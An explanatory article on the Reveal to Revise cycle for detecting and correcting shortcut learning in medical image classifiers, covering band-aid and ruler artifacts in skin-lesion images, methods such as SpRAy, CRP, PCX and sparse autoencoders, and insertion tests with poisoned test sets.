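# Reveal to Revise: finding and correcting learned artifacts in vision models, round by round

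## The problem and the correction cycle

Reveal to Revise is a procedure for finding and correcting image classifiers that have learned the wrong thing from their training data. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin proposed it in 2023 and extended it in 2025, with medical images as the main application. The standard example comes from skin cancer detection. In ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin lesion images, some pictures show a colorful band-aid next to the lesion. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) reports that these band-aids occur only in the largest class, melanocytic nevus, an ordinary benign mole. A neural network trained on the collection can therefore learn to treat a band-aid as a sign that a lesion is harmless, and may then classify a melanoma with a band-aid beside it as benign.

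Researchers usually check a trained model on a test set of labeled images that it did not see in training. This check is little use for the band-aid problem. ISIC 2019 has no ready-made labeled test set, so Anders and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training images, and such a split contains the same band-aids beside the same kind of mole. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes this as a general problem. When validation and test images share the flaw of the training images, average accuracy stays high and overstates how well the model will do elsewhere.

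Test scores can fail to reveal that a network relies on an artifact. In an earlier ISIC set of 21,654 images, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, found colorful patches in about half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. They trained one network on all the images and another only on images without patches, then compared their AUC, which measures how well a model ranks malignant above benign (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). Both networks reached 0.93 on the full test set, and they reached 0.87 and 0.88 on test images without patches. Heatmaps nevertheless showed that the network trained on all the images was using the patches as a sign of a benign lesion. Ordinary data can reveal some of this reliance, as *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports that standard models lose accuracy on benign images without a patch. But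 the collection contains no malignant lesion with a patch beside it, so no test set drawn from it can expose the dangerous error of classifying such a lesion as benign.

Experimenters can make the missing images themselves. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) cut band-aids out of some photographs and pasted them into the test images. The accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used image network, fell from 80.1% to 71.5%. They note that part of the drop may come from band-aids pasted over the lesion.

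### Terms

An *artifact*, such as the band-aid, is an image feature that correlates with the label because of how the data were collected, not because it is evidence for the task. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) note in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that artifacts differ in ways that matter for correcting them. A scanner's watermark has no medical meaning, whereas a dermatologist's pen mark has a medical purpose but does not make a lesion malignant. One can outline a ruler in an image, but not a slight color shift from a different scanner. Deciding that a feature is an artifact takes knowledge of the field, because an algorithm can detect only that the feature correlates with the label.

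A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on an artifact. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a popular photo collection had a source tag in the lower left corner, and an image classifier with excellent test accuracy had learned to rely on it. The classifier no longer recognized the horse when the tag was removed, and it labeled a Ferrari as a horse when the tag was pasted into the picture. The literature often calls such a model a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. Delzer and Bender explain that neural networks are prone to shortcuts because training tends to favor simple cues when several cues predict the label. For example, a bright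 patch of color is easier to fit than the irregular border of a melanoma.

An *attribution*, also called relevance, is a score for how much a pixel or internal unit contributed to a prediction. The pixel scores form a heatmap when laid over the image. The horse classifier's heatmap was brightest in the corner with the tag.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) is the attribution method that most of this work uses. It starts from the model's output score and passes that score backward, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit hands its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. Leaving out a tuning term that favors positive contributions, the rule that Anders and colleagues give is

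$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j} a_j w_{jk}} R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$, $a_j$ the activation of unit $j$ in the layer below, and $w_{jk}$ the weight that connects them. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 8 and received three quarters of its input from one lower unit and a quarter from another. They get 6 and 2. Nothing goes missing on the way down, so the pixel scores add up to the output: $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. That is why one can speak of the share of a prediction that falls on a band-aid.

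A *concept* is a feature that the model represents internally, such as "band-aid" or "dark irregular border". Sometimes a single neuron responds to a concept, but often several neurons respond to the same one, or one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Pahde and colleagues therefore prefer to look for concepts as directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons in a layer.

A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is such a direction. To get one for the band-aid, a researcher collects images with and without band-aids, records the activations each image produces in a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weight vector $h$ is the CAV, and it points toward the band-aid. Projecting the activations $a(x)$ of a new image onto it gives the *artifact score*, $s = h^{\top} a(x)$. A high score means the image probably contains a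 band-aid, but the score doesn't measure whether the model's diagnosis depends on the band-aid. The 2023 paper uses the opposite sign convention, in which the vector points from images with the artifact to images without it.

### The ISIC 2019 images

ISIC 2019 contains 25,331 images of eight lesion types, some malignant (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma) and others benign, such as moles and benign keratosis. The Reveal to Revise papers use 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Pahde and colleagues work with four real artifacts, meaning ones that were in the original images. The last column of the table follows from where each artifact occurs.

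| Artifact | Where it occurs | Likely error if a model relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | Only with melanocytic nevus (benign) | Missed cancer |
| Ruler | In all classes, known for appearing beside malignant lesions | False alarm |
| Skin marker | Known for appearing beside malignant lesions | False alarm |
| Reflection | Mainly with benign keratosis | Missed cancer |

A missing ruler or skin marker can also cause harm. A model that treats a ruler as evidence of cancer may be more likely to predict "benign" when the image has no ruler.

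Nobody knows for certain which images real artifacts affect or how strongly the model depends on them. Experimenters therefore also insert artifacts of their own, to create cases where they do know. In 2023 the team wrote the words "Clever Hans" into 10% of the melanoma images. In 2025 it put a black circle, like the view through a microscope, around 20% of them.

### The cycle

The algorithm takes a trained model and its labeled training data and returns a corrected model. One full pass, ending with a new audit, is a *round*. The table follows the pseudocode that Pahde and colleagues published in 2023.

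| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify weaknesses | Current model, training images | Suspicious behaviors, if there are any |
| 2a. Label images | Model, training images, suspicious behavior | The set of images that contain the artifact |
| 2b. Fit a CAV | Model, the labeled set, the other images | A direction that stands for the artifact |
| 2c. Locate the artifact | Model, CAV, the labeled set | A mask over the artifact in each image |
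| 3. Correct | Model, training images, and either the CAV or the masks | A revised model |
| 4. Evaluate | Revised model, images with labels, masks | Accuracy on original and altered images, attention left on the artifact |

Step 1 uses two tools to find artifacts such as band-aids. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) clusters the attributions of many images to find unusual ways of predicting, and concept relevance propagation (CRP) shows which concepts mattered for a prediction and where they lie in the image. SpRAy groups images with band-aids into a separate cluster, and CRP finds internal units that respond to band-aids. A person then looks at the images and recognizes the band-aid. The images in the cluster, or those that activate the units most, become the labeled set.

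The rest of step 2 turns that set into a CAV and masks that a correction can use. The CAV represents the band-aid inside the network. Running LRP backward from the CAV's score, instead of from the diagnosis, produces a heatmap of the band-aid, and applying a cutoff to the heatmap gives a mask. Some corrections need these masks to specify which pixels to penalize, and outlining band-aids by hand in hundreds of photographs is slow.

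In step 3 the practitioner chooses between two kinds of correction. One penalizes the model during further training for its sensitivity to the masked pixels. The other works inside the network, along the CAV, and one version of it needs no training. Anders and colleagues object to the simpler remedy of deleting every image with a band-aid and training again. It also discards the valid information in those images, which hurts most where data are scarce, and training from scratch can take a great deal of computation. The cycle may run several times, so each correction needs to take less computation than that. In the 2023 experiments, each correction adjusted only the last dense layers, for ten passes through the data.

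Step 4 tests the revised model in two ways. A *poisoned test set*, made by pasting the artifact into test images of every class, shows whether the band-aid still changes the model's prediction. The *artifact relevance*, the share of the attribution that falls on the band-aid, shows whether the model still attends to it. The search from step 1 then runs again on the revised model, and the loop ends when the search finds no further weakness.

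In the pseudocode, the stopping rule depends only on the search, not on the measurements of step 4. The loop can therefore end because the model is clean or because the search missed something. For example, on X-rays of children's hands, CRP revealed that a model was using the "L" marker that radiologists place in the picture, but SpRAy showed no cluster for it. A team that searched with SpRAy alone would have stopped too early. The 2025 version of the algorithm instead repeats until the model "converges", but its pseudocode does not define convergence, so the people running the cycle have to set their own threshold. It seems sensible to base that threshold on the measurements of step 4 as well as on the search.

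### Where the cycle came from

Each part of the cycle existed before 2023. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced SpRAy, an automated search, in 2019. Besides the horse tags, they found that a second model recognized airplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the picture, which they had missed when checking heatmaps by eye. They offered no method for repairing the models.

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) set out the basic exchange in explanatory interactive learning, and Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues developed it for deep networks in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020). The model picks an image and presents its prediction with an explanation, and a person checks both. If the prediction is right but the explanation points to something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant part, and the model trains on that feedback before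 the next image. In a test on clothing pictures with misleading pixels added, accuracy was 48% without feedback and 82% with one corrected copy of each training image. However, a program gave the feedback in this test, and its corrections were always complete. Real people would need much more effort to give it, and in 2023 Pahde and colleagues criticized the approach as slow and laborious. In their cycle, a person judges a cluster or a concept, which may cover hundreds of images at once.

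The closest forerunner is class artifact compensation (ClArC), which Anders and colleagues posted as a preprint in 2019 and published in 2022. ClArC already combined identification, modeling and correction: they extended SpRAy to datasets with hundreds of classes, modeled each artifact with a CAV, and removed its influence along that direction. Testing was harder because real artifacts such as band-aids look different in every photograph, so the team often simulated them by adding the CAV to the network's activations. This test is fair only if the CAV represents the band-aid, which they checked separately with heatmaps.

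The 2023 cycle added the masks, which let a researcher paste real band-aids into test images and quickly see whether the cutout shows a band-aid or part of the lesion. Pixel-level corrections, which had previously depended on hand-drawn outlines or rules written for one dataset, could now use the masks instead. The team also added CRP as a second search tool and ran the whole sequence repeatedly on one model, for three artifacts in turn.

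Labeling still took a lot of manual work. In the 2025 extension, Pahde and colleagues put a smaller loop inside step 2. It starts from a few images labeled as affected, fits a CAV, and ranks the remaining images by artifact score. A person checks only the top-ranked images and corrects their labels. The loop then refits the CAV and repeats until the labels stop changing. The team tested the extended cycle on four medical datasets, one of which contains heart recordings instead of images, and on both convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer type of network.

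Outside researchers have also had trouble with labeling. Delzer and Bender took their labels from SpRAy clusters and report that SpRAy struggled when the artifact was complex or when very few images broke the pattern. The 2025 inner loop can enlarge a small set of affected images, but a person or another method has to supply the first few.

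## Finding suspicious behavior

Those first few images come from step 1 of the cycle, the search for suspicious behavior. A team that already suspects band-aids can look for them, but it may not suspect that its model also relies on rulers or on the color of the skin around a mole. Finding such artifacts by reading heatmaps one at a time is slow. As Delzer and Bender point out, many images don't contain the artifact, so their heatmaps look sensible even if the model relies on it elsewhere. A person would have to read many heatmaps before concluding that the model doesn't rely on artifacts.

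Search methods therefore compare many predictions at once. Pahde and colleagues divide them into searches over images and searches over concepts, and both can start from the same grid of numbers. To build it, the team runs LRP on each image of one class, such as melanoma, from the melanoma score down to a chosen layer. In a convolutional network, a layer consists of channels (the papers also call them neurons), each of which scans the whole image for some pattern. LRP gives every channel a relevance at every position in the image, and the team keeps the largest value per channel, producing a grid with one row per image and one column per channel. Comparing the rows can reveal images that the model classifies in an unusual way, and comparing the columns can reveal channels that respond to something unusual.

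The usual measure for both comparisons is the cosine distance,

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 0 when two rows (or columns) have the same proportions and grows as the proportions diverge. Suppose a layer has three channels, for irregular borders, dark color and rulers. Two melanoma images with relevances (6, 3, 0) and (4, 2, 0) are at distance 0, because the model weighed the same features in the same ratio. A third image with relevances (1, 1, 7) is at a distance of about 0.8 from both.

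The team runs the analysis separately for each class. A model uses different features to recognize moles and melanomas, so if the grid mixed the two, the clearest groups would be the classes themselves. Within the melanoma images, the groups correspond to different ways the model arrives at "melanoma". This requires one search per class, and skipping a class can mean missing an artifact. For example, band-aids occur only beside ordinary moles, so a search of only the melanoma images cannot find them.

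### Searching over images

Pahde and colleagues run SpRAy on the skin images as follows:

1. Run LRP on every image of the class.
2. Keep either the pixel heatmaps, summed over the three color channels, or the internal relevances, which are the rows of the grid.
3. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of images.
4. Turn the distances into a two-dimensional plot in which similar images lie close together.
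5. Open the images in each group that stands apart, and work out what they share.

The original SpRAy also used spectral clustering, and Delzer and Bender set out the mathematics. Each heatmap $h_i$ gets a link to its nearest neighbors and no link to any other heatmap. The strength of a link is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. If $S$ is the matrix of links and $D$ the diagonal matrix of each image's total link strength, the next step is to compute $L = I - D^{-1}S$ and take the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. They give each image a short list of coordinates, on which an ordinary clustering algorithm such as k-means can work.

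The eigenvalues also help choose the number of clusters. If the images fell into three groups with no links between them, three eigenvalues would be zero, so a jump after the third smallest eigenvalue suggests three groups. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) uses this jump to pick out well-separated groups of brain scans, then averages the heatmaps within each group. It also shrinks the scans and heatmaps to 2 mm resolution before clustering. Delzer and Bender also recommend shrinking heatmaps, because it saves time and makes the clusters less sensitive to small shifts.

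The method did especially well in a simple test. Delzer and Bender colored half of the zeros in a set of handwritten digits red and left all other digits white. SpRAy split the zeros into two clean clusters, one where the network relied on color and one where it relied on shape.

Skin images are harder, and the choice between pixel heatmaps and internal relevances matters a lot. Pahde and colleagues inserted the black microscope circle into some melanoma images, then searched the melanoma class of a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network. With pixel heatmaps, images with the circle formed a cluster, but images with rulers were scattered across the plot. This is probably because the circle always sits in the same place, while a ruler can lie along any edge at any angle. Two heatmaps with rulers on opposite sides share few bright pixels, so the distance between them is large even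 though the model did the same thing in both images.

Internal relevances remove this problem because a channel that responds to rulers gets a high value wherever the ruler is in the image. When the team clustered the relevances after the third of the network's four blocks, both the ruler images and the circle images formed clusters. Another cluster contained a different kind of black circle, which was presumably already in the data.

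Deeper layers can also help separate overlapping features. Delzer and Bender note that some features, such as a color cast and a background texture, overlap in the image. No heatmap can distinguish them, but separate channels may respond to them. There is no rule for picking the best layer in advance, so it makes sense to try several. Pahde and colleagues mostly used the third block for ISIC 2019, but used the fourth for one of their searches.

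When a dataset has many classes, a person can't inspect every plot. Pahde and colleagues point to a method from the ClArC work that uses Fisher discriminant analysis to rank classes by how cleanly their clusters separate, so people can start with the most suspicious ones.

### Typical strategies

SpRAy plots draw attention to groups that lie far from the bulk of the images. Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) describe the bulk as well. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, fit a Gaussian mixture to the rows of the grid for each class $k$:

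$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

Here $\nu$ is the row of relevances for one image. The mixture treats the class as a few overlapping clouds of points, each with a center $\mu_i$, a shape $\Sigma_i$ and a weight $\lambda_i$ that gives its share of the images. Each center is a *prototype*, a typical way the model arrives at the class. The method makes a prototype readable by showing the training images nearest to the center and the channels with the highest relevance there.

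The mixture also helps explain single predictions. The difference $\nu - \mu_i$ between an image and its nearest prototype shows which concepts the model used more or less than usual. For one photograph of a flamingo, the model relied more on water and less on redness than it does for the typical flamingo.

Dreyer and colleagues show why typical behavior deserves as much attention as odd behavior. They examined the class "carton" in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The most characteristic concept of the class prototype was a faint gray watermark in Chinese covering the entire image. Among images far from the prototype, they also found a group of cartons with cats inside, where the network used cat features as evidence for "carton". An analysis of outliers would have found this group but might well have missed the watermark. When the team allowed more prototypes per class,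 the images with cats got their own prototype.

The team also compared design choices. In one test, it fitted a prototype to each of eight similar animal classes and checked how often new predictions matched the right prototype. Chance would be 12.5%. The share was 56% to 71% with LRP relevances, depending on the network, but only 28% to 40% with activations. An activation records that a feature is present even if the network ignores it for a given class, so activations make different strategies harder to tell apart. Gaussian mixtures also did better than k-means, which is simpler but doesn't account for the shape of each cloud.

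Using more prototypes gives more detail, but the prototypes change more when the team refits them on a different subset of the images. Estimating the shape of a cloud also becomes unreliable with few images, which is a concern for rare lesion types. Dreyer and colleagues leave choosing the number of prototypes automatically to future work. In practice, the team can try several numbers and check which prototypes recur.

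*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends PCX from classifiers to models that outline or locate objects, summing relevances over the image instead of taking the largest value.

Using PCX on ISIC 2019, Pahde and colleagues found a melanoma prototype that relied on the inserted circle and a prototype for ordinary moles that relied on red skin. Red skin was not one of the four real artifacts they set out to study.

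### Searching over concepts

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) starts from a channel instead of an image. It runs LRP backward from the output but lets relevance pass only through the chosen channel. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the image contributed to the prediction through that channel. CRP then collects example images, normally those in which the channel had the highest relevance for the prediction rather than those that activate it most, because a channel may respond strongly to a band-aid that later layers ignore. The display darkens the irrelevant parts of each example, so a person sees a row of band-aids instead of a row of skin photographs.

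In 2023, Pahde and colleagues used these displays to find channels in a VGG-16 for band-aids, rulers, skin markers and text they had inserted themselves. They recommend CRP for large datasets because the number of channels doesn't depend on the number of images. But a ResNet50 has 1,024 channels after its third block, and someone has to decide which ones to look at.

Clustering the channels shortens the list. Each column of the grid records how relevant one channel was across all images of the class, so two channels with similar columns matter for the same images. Pahde and colleagues compute the cosine distance between every pair of columns, plot the result, and look by eye for channels that lie apart from the rest. An anomaly detection algorithm could also find them. The method assumes that the network has spare capacity and uses several channels for similar things. If only one channel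 responds to rulers, it will be a lone point in the plot and easy to overlook.

Data-agnostic representation analysis (DORA) also compares channels, but uses images that activate each one strongly. It generates or collects these images for each channel, feeds them to the network, and records how strongly all the other channels respond. Two channels count as similar if they respond to each other's images. With generated images, DORA needs no dataset, which is useful for a model downloaded without its training data. But because DORA works with activations, it can show that a network detects rulers without showing that rulers affect the diagnosis.

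The table lists what Pahde and colleagues found in ResNet50 models trained on ISIC 2019. The black circle is the inserted artifact, and a dash means they give no result.

| Method | Melanoma | Ordinary mole | Benign keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy, pixel heatmaps | Black circle | – | – |
| SpRAy, internal relevances | Ruler, black circle | Band-aid | Reflection, skin marker |
| PCX | Black circle | Red skin | – |
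| Clustering channels by relevance | Ruler, bluish tint, black circle | Ruler, band-aid, white hair or lines | Reflection, ruler |
| DORA | Ruler, white hair | – | – |

SpRAy found skin markers in a benign class, although they are known for appearing beside malignant lesions. A reviewer who relied on the dataset's reputation would have looked in the wrong class. The same ruler channels stood out for both melanoma and benign keratosis, so suppressing them will affect both classes.

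The channel that responds to the bluish tint may be picking up valid evidence, because dermatologists regard a blue-white veil over a lesion as a sign of melanoma. The tint would be an artifact only if it came from the camera or the lighting, and the plot doesn't show where it came from.

No single method found everything. For ordinary moles, SpRAy found band-aids, PCX found red skin, and channel clustering found rulers and hair. The comparison is limited as a test of the methods because the team already knew about the main artifacts when it inspected the plots, and it judged the groups by eye. A team without that knowledge may find less and may spend much of its time on unusual groups that turn out to be clinically valid.

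### When the shortcut looks normal

Looking for outliers works only if the shortcut is unusual. Pahde and colleagues showed how the method can fail with PTB-XL, a collection of 21,837 electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. Each recording lasts ten seconds and has twelve leads, which are separate traces of the heart's electrical activity. The team inserted static noise into half of the recordings labeled with left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The noise was a constant high value in the first second of one lead.

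The network learned the shortcut. When the team added the noise to every test recording, the false positive rate for hypertrophy rose from 0% to 43%. Overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, because the error affects one of the 23 conditions in the data.

SpRAy grouped the noisy recordings together, but the group sat among the normal predictions, so a person looking for outliers in the plot would have had no reason to inspect it. When half of a class contains the artifact, relying on it is as typical as not relying on it. The red zeros are a similar case, since the two clusters were about the same size and only the color revealed the shortcut.

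Two other methods exposed the noise. Channel clustering separated out the channels that responded to it, because they differed from the other channels even though the noisy recordings did not stand out from the other recordings. PCX showed a prototype that relied on the same channels and covered 50% of the test data, exactly the share that the team had altered. Similarly, endoscopy images with an insertion tube, a real artifact, formed a coherent group that did not stand out, and PCX gave them a prototype.

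By contrast, the black circle that the team inserted into 20% of melanoma images formed a clear outlier cluster. The experiments don't show where between 20% and 50% a shortcut starts to look normal, and the answer probably depends on the network and the artifact. It makes sense to inspect the largest groups and prototypes as well as the strangest ones.

If nearly every image in a class contains the artifact, PCX may not separate it either, because all the prototypes will share it. The artifact can still show up in the list of relevant channels. For example, pacemakers in chest X-rays appeared in several prototypes, but one channel that seemed to respond to them scored high in most of the prototypes. SpRAy showed no cluster for the "L" marker on hand X-rays, possibly because nearly every image in that class contained the marker.

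PCX has also missed a strong shortcut. Pahde and colleagues trained a vision transformer on endoscopy images with a timestamp inserted into some of the diseased cases. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 42% when they added timestamps to the test images. Yet no prototype relied mainly on the timestamp, and the prototypes differed in clinically valid features instead. The team notes that the final-layer units of vision transformers are hard to interpret. They can take negative as well as positive values, so a large value doesn't simply mean that a concept is present. Channel clustering has also missed an artifact, showing no outlier for a brightness change in chest X-rays that SpRAy found easily.

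All of these methods end with a person looking at examples, which doesn't help if the artifact is invisible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that image compression and cameras leave in the pixels. They recompressed ImageNet so that images in the same class tended to share one of 22 compression settings, then trained networks on these images. The stronger the link between class and setting, the more the compression influenced the networks' predictions. When the link was strong, the networks also became worse at recognizing objects in the original test images.

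Such links also occur naturally. In a large collection of captioned web images, Stojnić and colleagues found that photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Medical collections could have the same problem. ISIC 2019, for example, combines images from several sources with different equipment. SpRAy might still group the affected images together, but a person looking at them would see nothing in common. It is therefore worth checking whether the images in a group share file information, such as source, camera or compression, before dismissing the group.

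### Sparse autoencoders

Channels are an awkward unit for a search, because the example images of a channel that responds to several unrelated things look like a jumble. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that breaks a layer's activations into cleaner parts. It rewrites the activations $x$ of an image as

$$x = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is a direction in the layer, $a_i(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present in the image, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the remaining error. Training keeps the error small while allowing only a few of the $a_i$ to differ from zero, for example 64 out of 30,000. Because each image can use so few components, a component tends to stand for one recognizable thing.

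Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, turned this into a search for shortcuts. They worked with CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions. A list of components shows only what a model can detect, so they added an attribution,

$$R_j \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

which estimates how much the output $y$ would fall if component $j$ were absent.

For the medical test on ISIC 2019, the team trained a simple linear classifier to separate melanoma from everything else, using image features from a version of CLIP adapted to skin lesions. Two of the most influential components for "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink background, and accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the relevance on average. The classifier was treating redness as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. When the team added red to the test images, accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5%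 to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

This matches the red-skin prototype that PCX produced for ordinary moles. The two findings come from different search methods and very different networks, which suggests the link between redness and benign lesions comes from the ISIC 2019 images. The same institute produced both findings, so a check by an outside group would still be useful. Redness is not always an artifact, since some melanomas are red. Dreyer and colleagues accept redness as evidence when it is in the lesion, but not when it is in the surrounding skin.

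Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of components, so the team also automated part of the selection. One rule flags highly relevant components that match none of the text labels people would expect. Another flags a component when its relevance for an image is more than three standard deviations above its usual value for the class. By applying the second rule and inspecting the flagged components manually, the team found over 220 failures on ImageNet categories. Some were artifacts, and others came from ambiguous words, such as "crane," which can mean a bird or a machine.

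They also compared sparse autoencoders with principal component analysis (PCA), an older way of finding directions in a layer. The autoencoder's components covered 5,363 distinct concept labels, compared with fewer than 500 for PCA, but these counts don't measure how many artifacts each method would find. Most of the autoencoder's components were hard to interpret, although the strongly activating ones tended to be clearer.

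Other work supports the same conclusion but tests the search for artifacts less thoroughly. *BlueGlass* (2025) reports a component in an object detector that responds to hands, and suggests that the detector may use a hand as a cue for the object it holds. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on about 910,000 CT and MRI images. Many components corresponded to anatomy or scan type. A language model could name them, and a second model checked the names. However, the images show normal anatomy, and the team did not look for shortcuts.

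### Vision-language models and automatic search

Vision-language models can describe images in words, which reduces how much people have to inspect by eye. *UNBOX* (2026) uses one to examine a classifier without access to its internals. It generates images that the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. The vision-language model describes each image in five short phrases, and the most frequent phrases become candidates for what the classifier relies on.

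UNBOX was tested on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. It used the descriptions to find images that break this pattern, then trained a new classifier to do well on them. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy on the group where it did worst, which is competitive with methods that have access to the model's internals. This score measures the descriptions only indirectly, because it also depends on the retraining.

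*CB-SLICE* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by testing on datasets with known error slices, which are groups of images that a model gets wrong for the same reason. It recovered these slices better than the competing methods on every benchmark. However, it applies only to concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of named concepts and then derive the class from it. The ResNet50 and VGG-16 classifiers discussed here are not built that way.

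Searching for errors is also limited in the band-aid case, because ISIC 2019 has no melanoma with a band-aid for the model to misclassify. SpRAy, PCX and CRP avoid this limit because they can expose a shortcut in correct predictions.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) aims to eliminate human inspection. It maps how concepts inside a vision transformer relate to each other, and flags a concept if the model relies on it for a class even though the two rarely go together in an unbiased setting. The examples are everyday ImageNet classes, such as freight cars and hummingbirds. Medical images are likely to be harder, because a general-purpose model is less likely to have learned which features belong with a benign keratosis.

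*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) describes images with a set of concepts that doesn't depend on the model. One of its tests ranks concepts by how much they overlap with a mask of a watermark. This requires already knowing where the artifact is, so the test is more relevant to removing artifacts than to finding them.

The evidence that the newer methods work well thus comes mostly from everyday photographs. For skin lesions, the most useful guides to choosing a method are still the comparison by Pahde and colleagues and the sparse autoencoder result on redness. The table below draws on both and on the failures described above.

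| Kind of artifact | Example | Where to start | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the same place | Black circle | SpRAy on pixel heatmaps | Misses objects that move around |
| A distinct object in varying places | Ruler, band-aid | SpRAy on internal relevances, or channel clustering | Depends on the layer, so try several |
| A color or brightness change | Red skin, brighter X-rays | PCX, SpRAy on internal relevances, or a sparse autoencoder | Example images may not make the feature obvious |
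| Present in a large part of the class | Noise in half of the ECG recordings | PCX and channel clustering | The affected images don't look unusual |
| Present in nearly the whole class | Watermark on cartons | CRP on the most relevant channels, and the concepts that PCX prototypes share | No separate group may form |
| Invisible to people | Compression or camera traces | Comparison of groups with file information | Looking at examples won't help |

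## Confirming that a finding is an artifact the model uses

A search can return a group of melanoma images with rulers, or a channel that responds to red skin. Before correcting the model, a team needs to know whether the feature is irrelevant to the diagnosis and whether the model's output depends on it. Either can be true without the other. Pahde and colleagues warn that unusual reasoning may be clinically valid but rare. Some melanomas have almost no pigment, and a model that recognizes them by their pink color will handle them differently from other melanomas. Suppressing pink would remove valid evidence. Rulers may appear in thousands of photographs without affecting the model's output, and correcting for them would then risk damaging valid features for no benefit.

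### Is the feature irrelevant?

Some features are easy to judge, while others are more debatable. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives an easy example, a hospital tag on an X-ray of a child's hand. The tag has no clinical bearing on the child's age.

Two questions help to tell whether a feature is an artifact. The first is whether the diagnosis would change if someone removed the feature from the patient. Wiping ink off the skin, for example, doesn't change whether a lesion is a melanoma. The second is why the feature correlates with the label in this dataset. If the reason is a habit of one clinic, the correlation may not hold at another.

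The team also has to identify the feature precisely. *DermArtifactDB*, a dataset of artifact labels for public skin images, separates dark corners from gel borders. Dark corners appear where light falls off toward the edge of a round lens, while gel borders are bright rings in the contact gel. Someone who notes only "a ring" may test the wrong one.

Ink can be a good predictor of melanoma because dermatologists often draw on the skin when a lesion looks suspicious. But a classifier that relies on ink is using the dermatologist's judgment instead of the lesion's appearance, so it doesn't help a patient whom no dermatologist has seen yet. Similarly, pacemakers appear more often in chest X-rays labeled with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but a model that relies on them instead of the heart's size may miss an enlarged heart in a patient without a pacemaker.

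The "L" marker on hand X-rays is harder to classify as an artifact. Pahde and colleagues explain that the dataset scales all hands to a similar size, so the lead marker looks larger beside a small child's hand. The marker's size therefore gives a rough measure of hand size, which does correlate with age. Using it is still a shortcut, because bone age is a judgment about how mature the bones are, and if a hospital used larger markers, every child would look younger to the model.

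Whether a feature is valid evidence can also depend on the class. Cat features are valid evidence for "cat" but not for "carton", so the team must judge each feature together with the class it supports. Validity can also depend on which classes the dataset contains. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that separates invasive melanomas from those still confined to the top layer of the skin. The researchers kept photographs with ink on them, reasoning that ink was less of a problem in a dataset with no benign lesions. They concede that ink might still matter if doctors are more likely to outline thick melanomas.

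### The insertion test

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a feature is to show it the same image with and without that feature. If $T$ is the operation that adds the artifact and $f_k(x)$ is the model's score for class $k$, the effect on one image is

$$\Delta_k(x) = f_k(T(x)) - f_k(x)$$

The lesion is the same in both versions, so a large change must come from the artifact or from the way the team added it. Applying $T$ to every test image gives the poisoned test set.

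Pahde and colleagues ran this test on the networks they had trained with the black circle inserted into melanoma images. The last two columns give the share of other lesions each network labeled melanoma.

| Network | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, circle added | False melanomas, original | False melanomas, circle added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| ResNet50 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
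| Vision transformer | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.85 |

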